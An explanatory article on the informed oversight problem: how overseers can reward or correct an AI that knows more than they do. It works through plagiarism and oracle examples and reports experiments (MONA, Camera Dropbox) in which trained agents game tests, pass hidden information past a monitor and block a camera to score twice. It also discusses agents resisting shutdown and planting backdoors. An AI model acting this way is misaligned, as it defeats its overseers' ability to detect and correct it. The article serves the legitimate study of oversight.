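# The informed oversight problem: what human overseers must understand to correct an AI

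## Why one might leave the translation to human overseers

The informed oversight problem is the open question in AI safety of how to reward or correct an AI system in a way that accounts for everything the system knows about its own action. Researchers call the system the agent. The overseer is the person or team, possibly with AI assistance, that judges the agent and can reward, correct or stop it.

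The informed oversight problem arises in a plan for making AI safe in which people judge what the agent does and the agent accepts their judgement. The plan is appealing because nobody has to define human values inside the agent's own model of the world. Defining values that way goes wrong even for values much simpler than human welfare.

### Ontologies and diamonds

An agent that plans needs a model of its surroundings. The concepts and variables in that model, such as objects, positions or temperatures, are the agent's ontology. Programmers often state a goal in terms of this ontology, usually as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world. An agent that is unsure what its action will lead to maximises the expectation of that number, which is its average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that is equally likely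 to lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 has an expectation of 5.

An agent's goal can become undefined when the agent learns a better model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, its goal may not refer to anything.

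The best-known example is *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. In it, an agent's goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, which seems to have a precise definition (carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms). Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and the agent's model stores each atom as an entry with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The program can then easily count diamond by looking for type-6 entries whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 entries.

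Then the agent finds evidence of nuclei and quantum fields. A person would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and carry on, but the agent has no rule for making that connection. If its hypotheses can contain only classical atoms, the simplest one that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. The agent would then plan to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains the computer.

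Arbital distinguishes two kinds of ignorance in this story. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know and still be unable to find diamonds inside the agent's model. The second kind can arise without a revolution in physics, as soon as the agent finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. It is normal in systems that learn their own variables from data. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI's model correspond to the things humans have concepts for.

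One solution would be a dictionary that translates the AI's concepts into a person's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes one using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities showing how. Given the values of some variables, one can work out how likely the values of the others are. A person's net might have a single variable for where a diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "out of the country". The AI's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. To translate, a program searches the points for the diamond and looks up which of the person's places contains it. This is easy only because the AI's variables are labelled in the example.

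De Blanc tried to find the dictionary without labels, using only the structure of the two models. The method searches for a map φ from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. To evaluate a new state, it uses φ to translate that state into probabilities over old states, then takes the expectation of the old utility function U. In a test, an agent whose goal was to stand at the right end of a four-cell corridor discovered that the corridor had five cells, and the best map from ten runs sent the new right end to the old one. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is not computationally feasible for large models.

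### Handing the judgement to people

Human welfare is much harder to define precisely than diamond, so programmers who cannot locate diamonds in a learned model are unlikely to locate welfare. A deferential agent, meaning one that leaves decisions to its overseer and accepts correction, seems to avoid this problem. It does not need a variable for welfare, because the people who judge its actions use their own concept of it.

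The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out one version in an essay, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur's behavior therefore depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. To keep him off the bridge, Hugh has to rate needless caution almost as highly as a safe crossing, for instance at 0.995. Christiano remarks that Hugh will find this easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering, which is already a modest demand for informed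 oversight.

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to be about as useful as goal-directed ones in most situations, and easier to define. They would also be less likely to lock in a mistake. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent handles unforeseen situations by doing whatever its overseer would most approve of. Mistakes should also be milder, since an apathetic overseer who rates carelessly would get a half-hearted agent rather than a hostile one.

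The drawback is that this approach limits performance. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits his decisions. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by strengthening Hugh, who can (hypothetically) think for a very long time, use powerful computers and many assistants, and rate small internal steps, such as how a chess program explores possible lines of play. Two of the worries he listed bear directly on ontology: whether the overseer would have to be extremely powerful, and whether the agent and programmers would already need a shared vocabulary. He was cautiously optimistic about both.

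Developers can also build the overseer's judgement into training. The overseer looks at an action or its result and gives it a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to produce more of what earned high rewards. Choosing these rewards well remains difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. In *Informed oversight* (March 2016), jessicat called this difficulty a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

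None of this works if the agent resists its overseer, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that by default it would. An agent that maximises some utility function U will usually achieve more of U if it keeps maximising U, so it has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing U, even if it knows that they meant to give it a different goal. *Corrigibility* calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps itself correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

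They thought this so important that failing to achieve it would be reason enough to abandon a project, but they could not achieve it even in theory for a shutdown button. If the agent values being shut down too little, it has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button, and if it values it too much, it has an incentive to get the button pressed. A correction that exactly balances these incentives produces an agent that will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button. They left the problem open. Even so, Nayebi (2026) still presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than a specification of all human value.

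Christiano (2017), in another essay called *Corrigibility*, used the word more broadly and was more hopeful. He argued that an agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences needs no special machinery to be corrigible. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that. Even a rough model of those preferences is enough for the agent to predict that people want the off switch to work, do not want to be lied to, and would like the model to improve. Christiano concluded that corrigibility marks out "a broad basin of attraction", in which an agent that starts close enough to acceptable behaviour tends to move closer. He also wanted such an AI to help its overseers stay informed about what it is doing.

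Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, had objected that these predictions look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easy compared with devising the deception. That seems right if the description is in terms the judge can use. But to notice that a person is wrong, an agent has to compare the person's belief with the facts. If it represents the facts in variables that no person uses, it must first work out which variables the belief is about, which is again the problem of ontology identification.

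### What an overseer can correct

Suppose an agent defers perfectly to its overseer. It stops on command, never tries to deceive, and takes whichever action the overseer rates highest. The overseer still has to rate the actions, and can lower an action's rating only for consequences they recognise. They can also shut the agent down without understanding it, but they have to recognise a problem to have a reason to do so.

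The agent's model may represent the reasons for a plan in the agent's own terms. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a reassessment of Christiano's proposal, gives the example of an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology. The AI might consider a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", and a supervisor who doesn't know what the phrase means cannot evaluate the plan. Unless someone restates the plan's expected effects as effects on things the supervisor cares about, the supervisor must rate the plan without knowing them. Deferring to the overseer therefore still requires translation, but in the communication between agent and overseer rather than in the agent's goal.

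Leaving the translation to human overseers still leaves some of it to the agent. Arbital points out that an agent unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them. If it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms and its model now contains only quantum fields, it has to translate that definition too. This looks like the easier part, since the agent has to keep track of only a few concepts rather than everything people value. The overseer's part is harder, and how hard depends on what lies between the overseer and the consequences of the agent's actions.

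Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant lowers a reactor's temperature by four degrees and speeds up the flow through a filter. Output rises, but the new settings also release a pollutant that will damage the lungs of people who live downwind. The agent's model reflects this. The engineers who oversee the plant would reverse the change at once if they knew.

In the simplest case, the cause is a well-known toxic gas escaping through a vent that has no instrument on it. This is an observation gap, meaning that the overseers don't see the relevant fact but would understand it immediately if they did. A camera or gas detector on the vent would close the gap. In a large system, the hard part may be knowing where to look. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows a person snapshots of two possible worlds, one of which includes a genocide in an obscure country. Unless the AI already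 treats that difference as important enough to point out, the person will probably miss it and rank the two worlds alike.

In another version of the example, every vent and pipe has instruments, and the plant emits three harmless gases that combine into the toxic one some hours later, on humid days with strong sun. Every step follows from textbook reactions, but simulating one evening's settings takes a month, and the agent changes the settings daily. The engineers now have an inference gap, because they see the data but cannot work out from it that the toxic gas will form. More computing time, more chemists or a faster simulation would help, but another camera would not.

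For the third case, suppose that no textbook describes how the gases affect each other. The agent has learned from years of plant records and hospital admissions, and its model contains a variable, *q*, computed from several hundred readings. *q* tracks a state of the mixture that chemists have never named. When *q* is high, people develop lung problems years later. This is a concept gap, because the engineers have no concept in which to state the relevant fact. A camera would show them only clear air, and a bigger computer wouldn't help because their equations treat the mixture as inert. They could look inside the agent's model and see that *q* is 0.83 tonight, but they still wouldn't know whether that is good or bad.

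Christiano and colleagues give a similar example from computing, in which an attack corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that rests on physics no human understands. An observer who drew every conclusion that human concepts allow would still miss it. The researchers doubt that real mismatches will often involve deep physics. They worry most about messier cases, in which a person would not recognise the internal variables as abstractions at all. *q* is a mild example, since it has a single value and a steady link to something people care about.

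The engineers could close the concept gap by studying *q* and giving it a name, much as chemists learned to talk about acidity. But somebody has to find the link between *q* and lungs before the agent moves on to other settings and variables. Asking the agent to explain itself in plain words would be quicker, but training on human judgements may teach it to say what the engineers would have concluded anyway.

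The engineers might also adopt a blanket rule and give a low rating to anything they do not understand. They would then lose much of the agent's value, because it is most useful where it knows more than they do. The rule would also miss this change, because the engineers know temperatures and flow rates well and would see nothing in four degrees to suggest that *q* exists.

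## The original argument that a smarter overseer can still be misled

The engineers at the chemical plant were at a disadvantage because the agent knew some chemistry that they did not. One remedy is to make the overseer smarter than the agent. Christiano had a plan for this, called iterated amplification, in which people work with many copies of the current AI and the whole team oversees the training of the next one. His early essays on oversight explain why the team could still be misled, even if it is always more capable than the agent it trains.

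### When seeking approval is the same as trying one's best

The hopeful half of the argument is in *Adequate oversight*, which Christiano wrote in February 2016. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, such as a report or a plan. Nobody knows U(y) exactly, so the agent and the overseer each estimate it. The agent's estimate is E[U(y) | I_A], the expected value given its information, I_A. The overseer's estimate is E[U(y) | I_B], where I_B is the overseer's information, and the agent receives this estimate as its reward, B(y). An agent that wants approval picks the output with the highest expected reward, E[B(y) | I_A].

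If I_B contains everything in I_A, then

E[B(y) | I_A] = E[ E[U(y) | I_B] | I_A ] = E[U(y) | I_A].

The first step substitutes the definition of B(y). The second uses the law of total expectation, which implies that the average estimate you expect from a better-informed person must equal your own estimate. Suppose a junior doctor gives a treatment a 70% chance of working, and a senior doctor has read the same notes and also seen a scan. The junior might think the scan has a 60% chance of being good, and expect the senior to say 90% if it is good and 40% if it is bad. The average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. If the average were 80, the junior would already have a reason to believe 80%.

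So the agent cannot find an output that it expects the overseer to overrate. The overseer will still make mistakes, but the agent cannot predict their direction. jessicat's condition is that B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent. When it holds, the output the agent expects to earn the most approval is also the one it believes is best.

The derivation needs I_B to contain I_A when the agent chooses. That may be true when the task begins, since the overseer has read the same input and knows more about the world. But as the agent thinks, it notices something, C, that the overseer has allowed for only as one possibility among many. The agent now chooses y to maximise E[B(y) | I_A, C], while its own estimate of the value is E[U(y) | I_A, C]. The law of total expectation no longer guarantees that these are equal, and the agent may know which way the overseer is wrong.

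More computing power helps the overseer only if it leads them to C. Similarly, a professor usually knows more history than a student but has not read every book the student borrowed.

### The plagiarised review

In March 2016 Christiano posed this gap as a problem for others to solve. An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B looks at both and gives a reward B(x, y), and training searches for a version of A that earns high rewards. But B actually cares about U(x, y). The task is to change the training procedure so that the trained agent maximises U(x, y) to the best of its ability. A must never use what it knows against B, but its output doesn't have to be brilliant.

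Christiano's main example is plagiarism. Suppose an agent has to write an original critical analysis using a library of a million books. The overseer has time to check 10,000 of them, ten times as many as the agent can read. The agent finds an excellent old essay in one book and copies it. If the overseer picks books at random, the chance of checking that book is 1%.

Suppose a brilliant original analysis is worth 1 to the overseer, a copied one is worth −1, and the agent's own honest effort is worth 0.6, which the overseer can see. The overseer receives a brilliant analysis from an unknown source, puts the probability of copying at 5%, and gives a reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The agent therefore earns more in training by copying than by doing its own work, and the 1% chance of discovery barely changes that. Even if the overseer could have written a better analysis than either,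 that would not help determine where this one came from.

The overseer's 5% suspicion may be exactly right on average, given what an overseer can see, so it isn't a sign of carelessness. But the agent knows whether this particular analysis belongs to the 5%.

### A version with an oracle

The library example could have a practical answer, such as a better search engine, so Christiano also described a toy model that counts only queries to a black box, or oracle, and puts no limit on thinking. For example, the oracle could have two functions. *Check* takes a 200-bit string y and returns ten random-looking bits. *Shortcut* takes a ten-bit string x and any 80-bit string z, and returns a y for which Check(y) = x. The agent receives x and must find a y for which Check(y) = x. The overseer wants it to do this without using Shortcut, much as a teacher does not want a copied essay.

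An honest agent tries one y after another. Each has a 1 in 2^10 chance of passing, so the search takes about 1,024 queries on average. A cheating agent makes up a z and needs one query. Both answers pass when the overseer runs Check on them.

To find out whether the agent cheated, the overseer can try different values of z in Shortcut and see whether any returns y. If the agent was honest, none will (y is 200 bits long, so the chance of a coincidental match is negligible), and an overseer who wants to be certain has to try all 2^80 values. That is about 1.2 × 10^24 queries, which would take 38 million years at a billion per second. Even an overseer with a million times the agent's budget could complete only a tiny fraction of the search.

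The model also shows the problem with asking an agent for evidence. A cheating agent could prove its guilt by disclosing z, which the overseer can confirm with a single query, but it has every incentive not to. No short disclosure can prove that an honest agent is innocent, because its innocence is a fact about all 2^80 strings. A log of a thousand failed guesses wouldn't prove it either, since a cheating agent that already has y can write a log to fit it.

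In this puzzle, the overseer could choose a random list of guesses beforehand and accept only the first one that passes. jessicat mentions a similar repair, in which the overseer rewards the agent for generating its output in a provably random way, but says it doesn't seem to carry over to problems much different from the puzzle. For example, an overseer who asks for an essay doesn't want a randomly generated one.

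### Trying to make the agent explain itself

Most fixes try to get the missing information from the agent, which already has it. One is to build the agent from a kind of model whose workings the overseer can read. If the agent has to fetch books through an external memory, the overseer can see which ones it opened and compare them with the analysis. But a network that memorised a book during training may reproduce it without opening anything, and if the most capable kinds of model are hard to read, requiring readable ones reduces performance. jessicat accepts that an overseer who could use all of the agent's thoughts could judge it properly, but the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind is organised.

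Another possible fix is to train a separate agent to explain the first one's output. If this explainer sees only the analysis, it has to search the library for a source, which it can do no better than the overseer. If it sees the first agent's internal workings, it has the same difficulty understanding them as the overseer. Somebody also has to reward the explainer. An explanation may change the overseer's mind for the worse, and the overseer cannot tell whether it has without already knowing the answer.

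A single agent could instead produce both the output and the explanation, with a reward equal to the overseer's approval plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. William Saunders describes the resulting conflict in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. When a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of an action, the agent tends either to withhold the explanation or to choose actions that are easy to explain but not necessarily good.

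In the plagiarism example, adjusting the weights can't make honest work the most rewarded option. Honest work earns 0.6 and has little to disclose. Silent copying earns 0.9. Copying with a full confession earns −1 for the action plus a bonus *w* for the explanation. If *w* is below 1.9, silent copying earns the most. If *w* is above 1.9, copying and confessing earns the most, so the overseer is rewarding plagiarism.

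Christiano also considered splitting the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network's parameters to raise its reward. The reward for approval would adjust only the part of the network that chooses the output, and the reward for informativeness would adjust only the part that explains it. Revealing the copying would then not reduce the explaining part's reward. But the choosing part would not be rewarded for being easy to explain, and could reach its decisions in a way that the explaining part cannot follow. If both parts share inner layers, the reward for approval would still favor any change to those layers that makes the copying harder to find.

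### Saunders's two proposals

An overseer that can catch cheating only rarely could compensate by making the punishment more severe. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, takes this idea from Jeremy Bentham, who held that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. The overseer needs a method that detects a forbidden action with some probability p above zero, such as checking a random set of books in the library example. The penalty for a detected offence is inversely proportional to p.

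Suppose the chance of detection is 1% and undetected copying has a reward of 1. With a penalty P, copying has an expected reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P, which is negative when P exceeds 99. An agent that understands this will prefer any honest analysis with a reward of zero or more. The same reasoning applies in the oracle model, where the overseer can test one random z. The chance of detection is then 1 in 2^80, so the penalty must exceed 2^80 − 1.

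That second figure suggests a problem with Saunders's assumption that the agent correctly models how the overseer gives rewards. An agent trained by trial and error learns about a punishment by receiving it. To estimate an action's average reward to within ε, it needs roughly as many trials as the variance of the reward divided by ε². With a 1% chance of losing 99 and a 99% chance of gaining 1, the variance is 99, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 9,900 trials, which is a lot but feasible. In the oracle model, the agent would cheat about 10^24 times before anyone punished it once.

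Trainers could show the agent staged examples of copied essays and the penalties they attract. The agent might conclude that the overseer punishes plagiarism in general, or only the methods of plagiarism in the examples. The difference matters because the overseer most needs protection from tricks that nobody thought to stage.

Saunders also points out odd side effects when the agent is unsure whether it is doing anything wrong. An agent that has not read the whole library may not know whether its analysis resembles a book it never saw. So many people have written about Shakespeare that an accidental resemblance is likely, so the agent would rather analyse an obscure blog post, even if the overseer has more use for an essay on Shakespeare. Worse, the agent gains by choosing actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. The overseer could shrink this incentive by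 estimating the chance of detection for each action and scaling the penalty to match, but Saunders expects a cautious estimate to remove only part of it.

To handle more than plagiarism, the overseer could forbid any action that some further explanation would show to be worse than it looks, and check for this by sampling possible explanations at random. Most random strings are harmless gibberish, but a few might be persuasive and false, and could convince the overseer that a safe action is forbidden.

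In Saunders's proposal about explanations, the overseer judges each action before seeing its explanation, but in light of every explanation from earlier episodes, and rewards only new information. An agent that finds a bad action that looks good does best by presenting it with a full explanation, which earns both rewards. If it tries the same thing again, the overseer recognises the trick and gives little reward for either the action or the explanation. Each action is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by withholding the explanation until later. This removes the conflict in the earlier scheme, but the overseer still rewards each kind of deception once.

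This method works better when the agent's explanations are general. "I copied this from book 48,112" protects the overseer against copying from one book, while "I take old essays, change the names and reorder the paragraphs" protects against copying from many more sources. Saunders concedes that the method fails for deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way. Even when a general explanation exists, an agent may learn to carry out a deception well before it learns to explain it, and the overseer cannot notice the deception during that time. Training would also be hard, because the agent gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once.

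### Why not reward only what one understands?

All of these schemes assume that an overseer might reward an output without understanding why it is good. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, questioned that assumption, because an overseer who cannot see the rationale for an action can give it a low rating. This limits the agent to actions its overseer can understand, but in iterated amplification the overseer becomes more capable at every stage, so the limit rises. The agent could also attach an explanation to help the overseer see the rationale. Dai proposed that the overseer rate each action as though the overseer had thought of it.

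Christiano replied that such an agent would not be competitive, meaning that it would perform much worse than an AI built without the safety measure. Suppose that some action X works well in practice, but finding out why is very hard. Christiano thought it plausible that intelligent behaviour depends heavily on regularities of this kind. An overseer who insists on knowing why an action works cannot reward X. A later, stronger overseer may understand X, but by then the agent could be using a more sophisticated action Y that this overseer cannot explain. In an interview, he gave the example of an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way because of an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see how it turns out, or they can refuse and give up many of the things the AI could do for them.

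As a middle course, Dai suggested that the overseer could approve X based on its record of good results, without being able to say why. Christiano answered that this brings back the original danger, because the agent may know that the results only looked good. The overseer would then be rewarding the agent for seeming to succeed.

He also doubted that an overseer could apply the rule at all. The rule divides actions into those we understand and those we don't, but in practice any action has many consequences that we understand and many that we don't. One example is the four-degree change at the chemical plant, which looked perfectly familiar to the engineers.

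An overseer sometimes needs a hint to see why an action is bad, and the agent that proposed the action has little reason to give one. Developers could train a second AI to argue against the first, a method called debate, but whether debate works is a separate question. An agent can also know something because of a complicated pattern across all its training data, and a short hint may not be enough to convey it.

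Christiano's later essay, *Informed oversight*, made the disagreement clearer. It replaces the library with a computer network that an agent has to defend against attackers. The agent earns a high reward when the overseer concludes that no attack took place, so training favours whatever leads the overseer to that conclusion, whether that is stopping attacks or disabling the means of detecting them. The overseer might watch every bit that crosses an interface and learn almost nothing, because harmless and harmful streams of bits can look alike.

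Dai asked why an agent would deliberately cause trouble, and how it could come to understand more than its overseer. Both can happen without malice, because training adjusts the agent's parameters over a great deal of data and keeps whatever reasoning helps the agent earn reward. The overseer can study the same data, but an explicit procedure is not guaranteed to recover everything that training built into the agent.

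Dai also reasonably objected that people who defend their own networks could fall into the same trap, by trying many settings and keeping one that happens to fool an imperfect detector. Christiano had argued earlier that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves know why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. He accepted that reasoning of the form "things like this have gone well before" is too useful to leave out, and that it exposes even a cautious approval-directed agent to the same risk. This seems to me to weaken any sharp contrast between overseeing and doing, but it doesn't rescue the rule, because training an agent amounts to a powerful search.

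### MONA, a method that rewards foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a rule closely similar to Dai's. They trained agents to follow only those plans that an overseer expects to turn out well. The method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The researchers designed it for cases in which the overseer cannot detect the bad behaviour.

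Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for its current action plus expected later rewards. If an early action makes a later one easier to fake, training reinforces the early action too. MONA prevents this by training the agent to maximise r_I + r_A at each step, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without looking at what the action led to.

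In one of the test environments, a language model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then a program, which the environment grades with those same test cases. The model is rewarded for correct tests, but nothing checks whether they are thorough. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all have the same correct answer, so that a trivial program passes them. The MONA agent's reward for writing tests doesn't depend on how its program later scores, and an overseer who reads the tests prefers thorough ones. The MONA agent scored lower on the reward measured during training, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

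In a second environment, a model reviews loan applications while a monitor looks for any mention of the applicant's nationality, a factor that affects how the loan performs. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the nationality along in coded form. The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined published results in which an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

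Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an ordinary agent can gain from controlling every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only from controlling the current state, reward and approval. The informed oversight problem remains because the agent still has a reason to take any single action that can win the overseer's approval, such as producing the plagiarised analysis. The researchers say that MONA does not solve such cases and recommend combining it with other methods of oversight. They add that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer rates it may make this kind of cheating more likely.

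The drawback is the one Christiano predicted, that an overseer may reject good actions they don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder until after the game, when they saw it was brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have marked it down. Learning from results was safe in Go because the goal is perfectly specified. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw, and people can't reliably tell which. Because the risks from AI were still limited in early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, but for much more capable ones.

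They also found that Dai's middle course is dangerous in practice. When approval depended on how actions had turned out, multi-step cheating could return, even though the agent still optimised one step at a time. Moderate errors in the overseer's foresight did less harm.

The near-perfect figures for Camera Dropbox come from an overseer with exact foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the difference between them served as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to cheat. The result is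 therefore little evidence of whether an imperfect overseer can prevent cheating, but it does suggest that when the overseer's foresight is poor, the agent's usefulness suffers first.

### A narrower demand

In Christiano's later view, the overseer needs to understand less than the early examples might suggest. The overseer has to know every particular thing the agent knows about its action, a condition he made precise as "epistemic domination", but this requires less than understanding how the agent works. For example, a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although the user could hardly have chosen its coefficients by hand.

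He also did not think that every gap in the overseer's knowledge leads to disaster. A system that gives true answers only in the cases someone checks is probably not catastrophic in itself. It becomes catastrophic when it also optimises and steers events towards cases that nobody checks. The overseer's ignorance alone is therefore less worrying than the plagiarism example implies, and the main concern is agents that search for actions their overseers will misjudge.

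## What an overseer would have to know

To check that an overseer knows everything an agent knows, we need a definition of what it means for a program to know something and a way to tell which of two sets of beliefs is better informed. Christiano proposed both in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He called the resulting property "ascription universality", deliberately choosing an awkward name to save better ones for improved definitions.

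### What a program believes

People can easily find out what the overseer believes by asking it. Christiano calls the overseer A and assumes that it answers questions in a fixed language such as English. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it replies "probably", then A believes that there probably are. This method would fail for someone who lies or speaks only Spanish, but it suits an overseer whose answers people intend to use.

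Christiano lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to the agent, an arbitrary computation C that may lie or have no language. One can assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense, such as that Black wins a certain line of play. One can also check how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for 113,327, which is prime, and would have returned 0 if the number had been composite, then in a sense it knows that 113,327 is prime. Christiano wasn't sure this could be made exact, since 113,327 could not have been composite. The same methods work on parts of a program. A part that arranges data in memory may have beliefs about which data the program will use soon.

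Different methods can attribute different beliefs to the same program. Christiano requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method finds, without trying to pick the right method. A method is reasonable, roughly, if it doesn't do the difficult reasoning itself. For example, a program that prints "yes" in reply to everything will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's last theorem is true. A method that concludes from this that the program believes the theorem isn't reasonable, because all the mathematics comes from the method.

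Ascribing beliefs to a program generously adds little to what an overseer must know, because beliefs are hard to match only when the program has done real work to make them accurate. If someone ascribed to an adding machine beliefs about which sums please God, the overseer could easily match them.

### Domination

True information sometimes makes an estimate worse, so defining a better-informed overseer as one whose estimates are closer to the truth on every question would set a standard that no overseer could meet. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll gives an even number a probability of 1/2. If they then learn that the roll was at most 3, they lower the probability to 1/3, which is further from the truth.

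Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, the judge. Let 𝔼 be the judge's expectations, 𝔼¹ the overseer's, and 𝔼² the ones ascribed to the agent. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The left side is the judge's own estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is the estimate the judge then expects the overseer to give. "Nice" means that Φ is simple to define and, roughly, that it concerns only finitely many of the estimates, each to limited precision. Without a limit like this, paradoxes could arise when X is about what the overseer believes.

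For example, let X be 1 if a reactor's new settings are safe and 0 if they are not. The judge learns that the overseer gives safety a probability of 0.9 and the agent gives it 0.2. The right side is 0.9, so if the overseer dominates the agent, the judge must also say 0.9. A judge who says 0.6 because the agent may have noticed something doesn't think the overseer has accounted for everything the agent knows. At the chemical plant, anyone who had heard about *q* would move their estimate much closer to the agent's.

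When the equation holds for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the agent, the overseer epistemically dominates the agent, and the plagiarism problem disappears. Suppose the overseer rewards each action with its expected value, and the agent picks action a over action b because a has the higher reward. Let X be U(a) − U(b), and let Φ include the overseer's positive estimate of X and the agent's beliefs about the two actions. The right side of the equation is positive, so the left side is too. The judge therefore expects a to be the better action even after learning what the agent knows about it, including whether the agent copied the essay.

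Christiano's earlier condition, that the overseer has all the agent's information, is a special case of the new definition. If the overseer also has all the judge's information and the same prior beliefs, the equation follows from the law of total expectation. The new definition also covers an agent and overseer who see the same data but draw different conclusions.

Christiano gives the example of an agent that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take it over. If there is good reason to think the backdoor will work, an overseer that dominates the agent knows about it. The overseer can still lose through bad luck, because the agent may rely on an assumption that looks silly but turns out to be right. Domination only means that the judge has no reason to expect the agent to win. If someone tries a million agents and keeps the one that fools the overseer, its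 success is no longer a surprise, so the overseer has to dominate the whole selection process.

### How much stronger the overseer must be

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since a large enough computation will contain knowledge the overseer lacks. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, A[C], each with resources that depend on the computation C it oversees. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C.

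He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares this to a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. He hopes that an overseer with a computing budget of *kn* can dominate computations with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k*. If *k* is 3, an agent that uses 1,000 units of computation needs an overseer that uses 3,000. If the requirement grew with the square of *n*, the overseer would need a million. A constant factor is manageable because the overseer doesn't have to check everything. An overseer that uses ten times as much computation as the agent adds only 10% to the total if it evaluates one action in a hundred.

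In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and every search it makes finds the best possible answer. One example is a debate between two perfect debaters. In the practical version, the overseer also gets C as a hint. For example, the debaters might share the agent's weights and activations (its parameters and internal signals) throughout training. Another candidate is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary organisation in which a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Christiano thought none of his practical versions would be universal without further ideas.

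### Three programs that are hard to dominate

The judge may have good grounds to trust reasoning that nobody understands, if it has worked well before, so an overseer should not ignore reasoning merely because it cannot follow it. In Christiano's main hard cases, C searches for a program f that correctly answers a set of past questions, then runs f on new ones. Its success on the past questions gives the judge a reason to trust f, so the overseer has to know what f's workings imply.

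The easiest case is a program that makes deductions from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The overseer can follow each step and see how well the axioms explain the past answers. Suppose the overseer first gives the axioms a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and the answers are 10,000 times as likely if the axioms are true as if they are false. By Bayes' theorem, the axioms then have a probability of about 91%. The overseer can adopt them and draw the same conclusions as the program.

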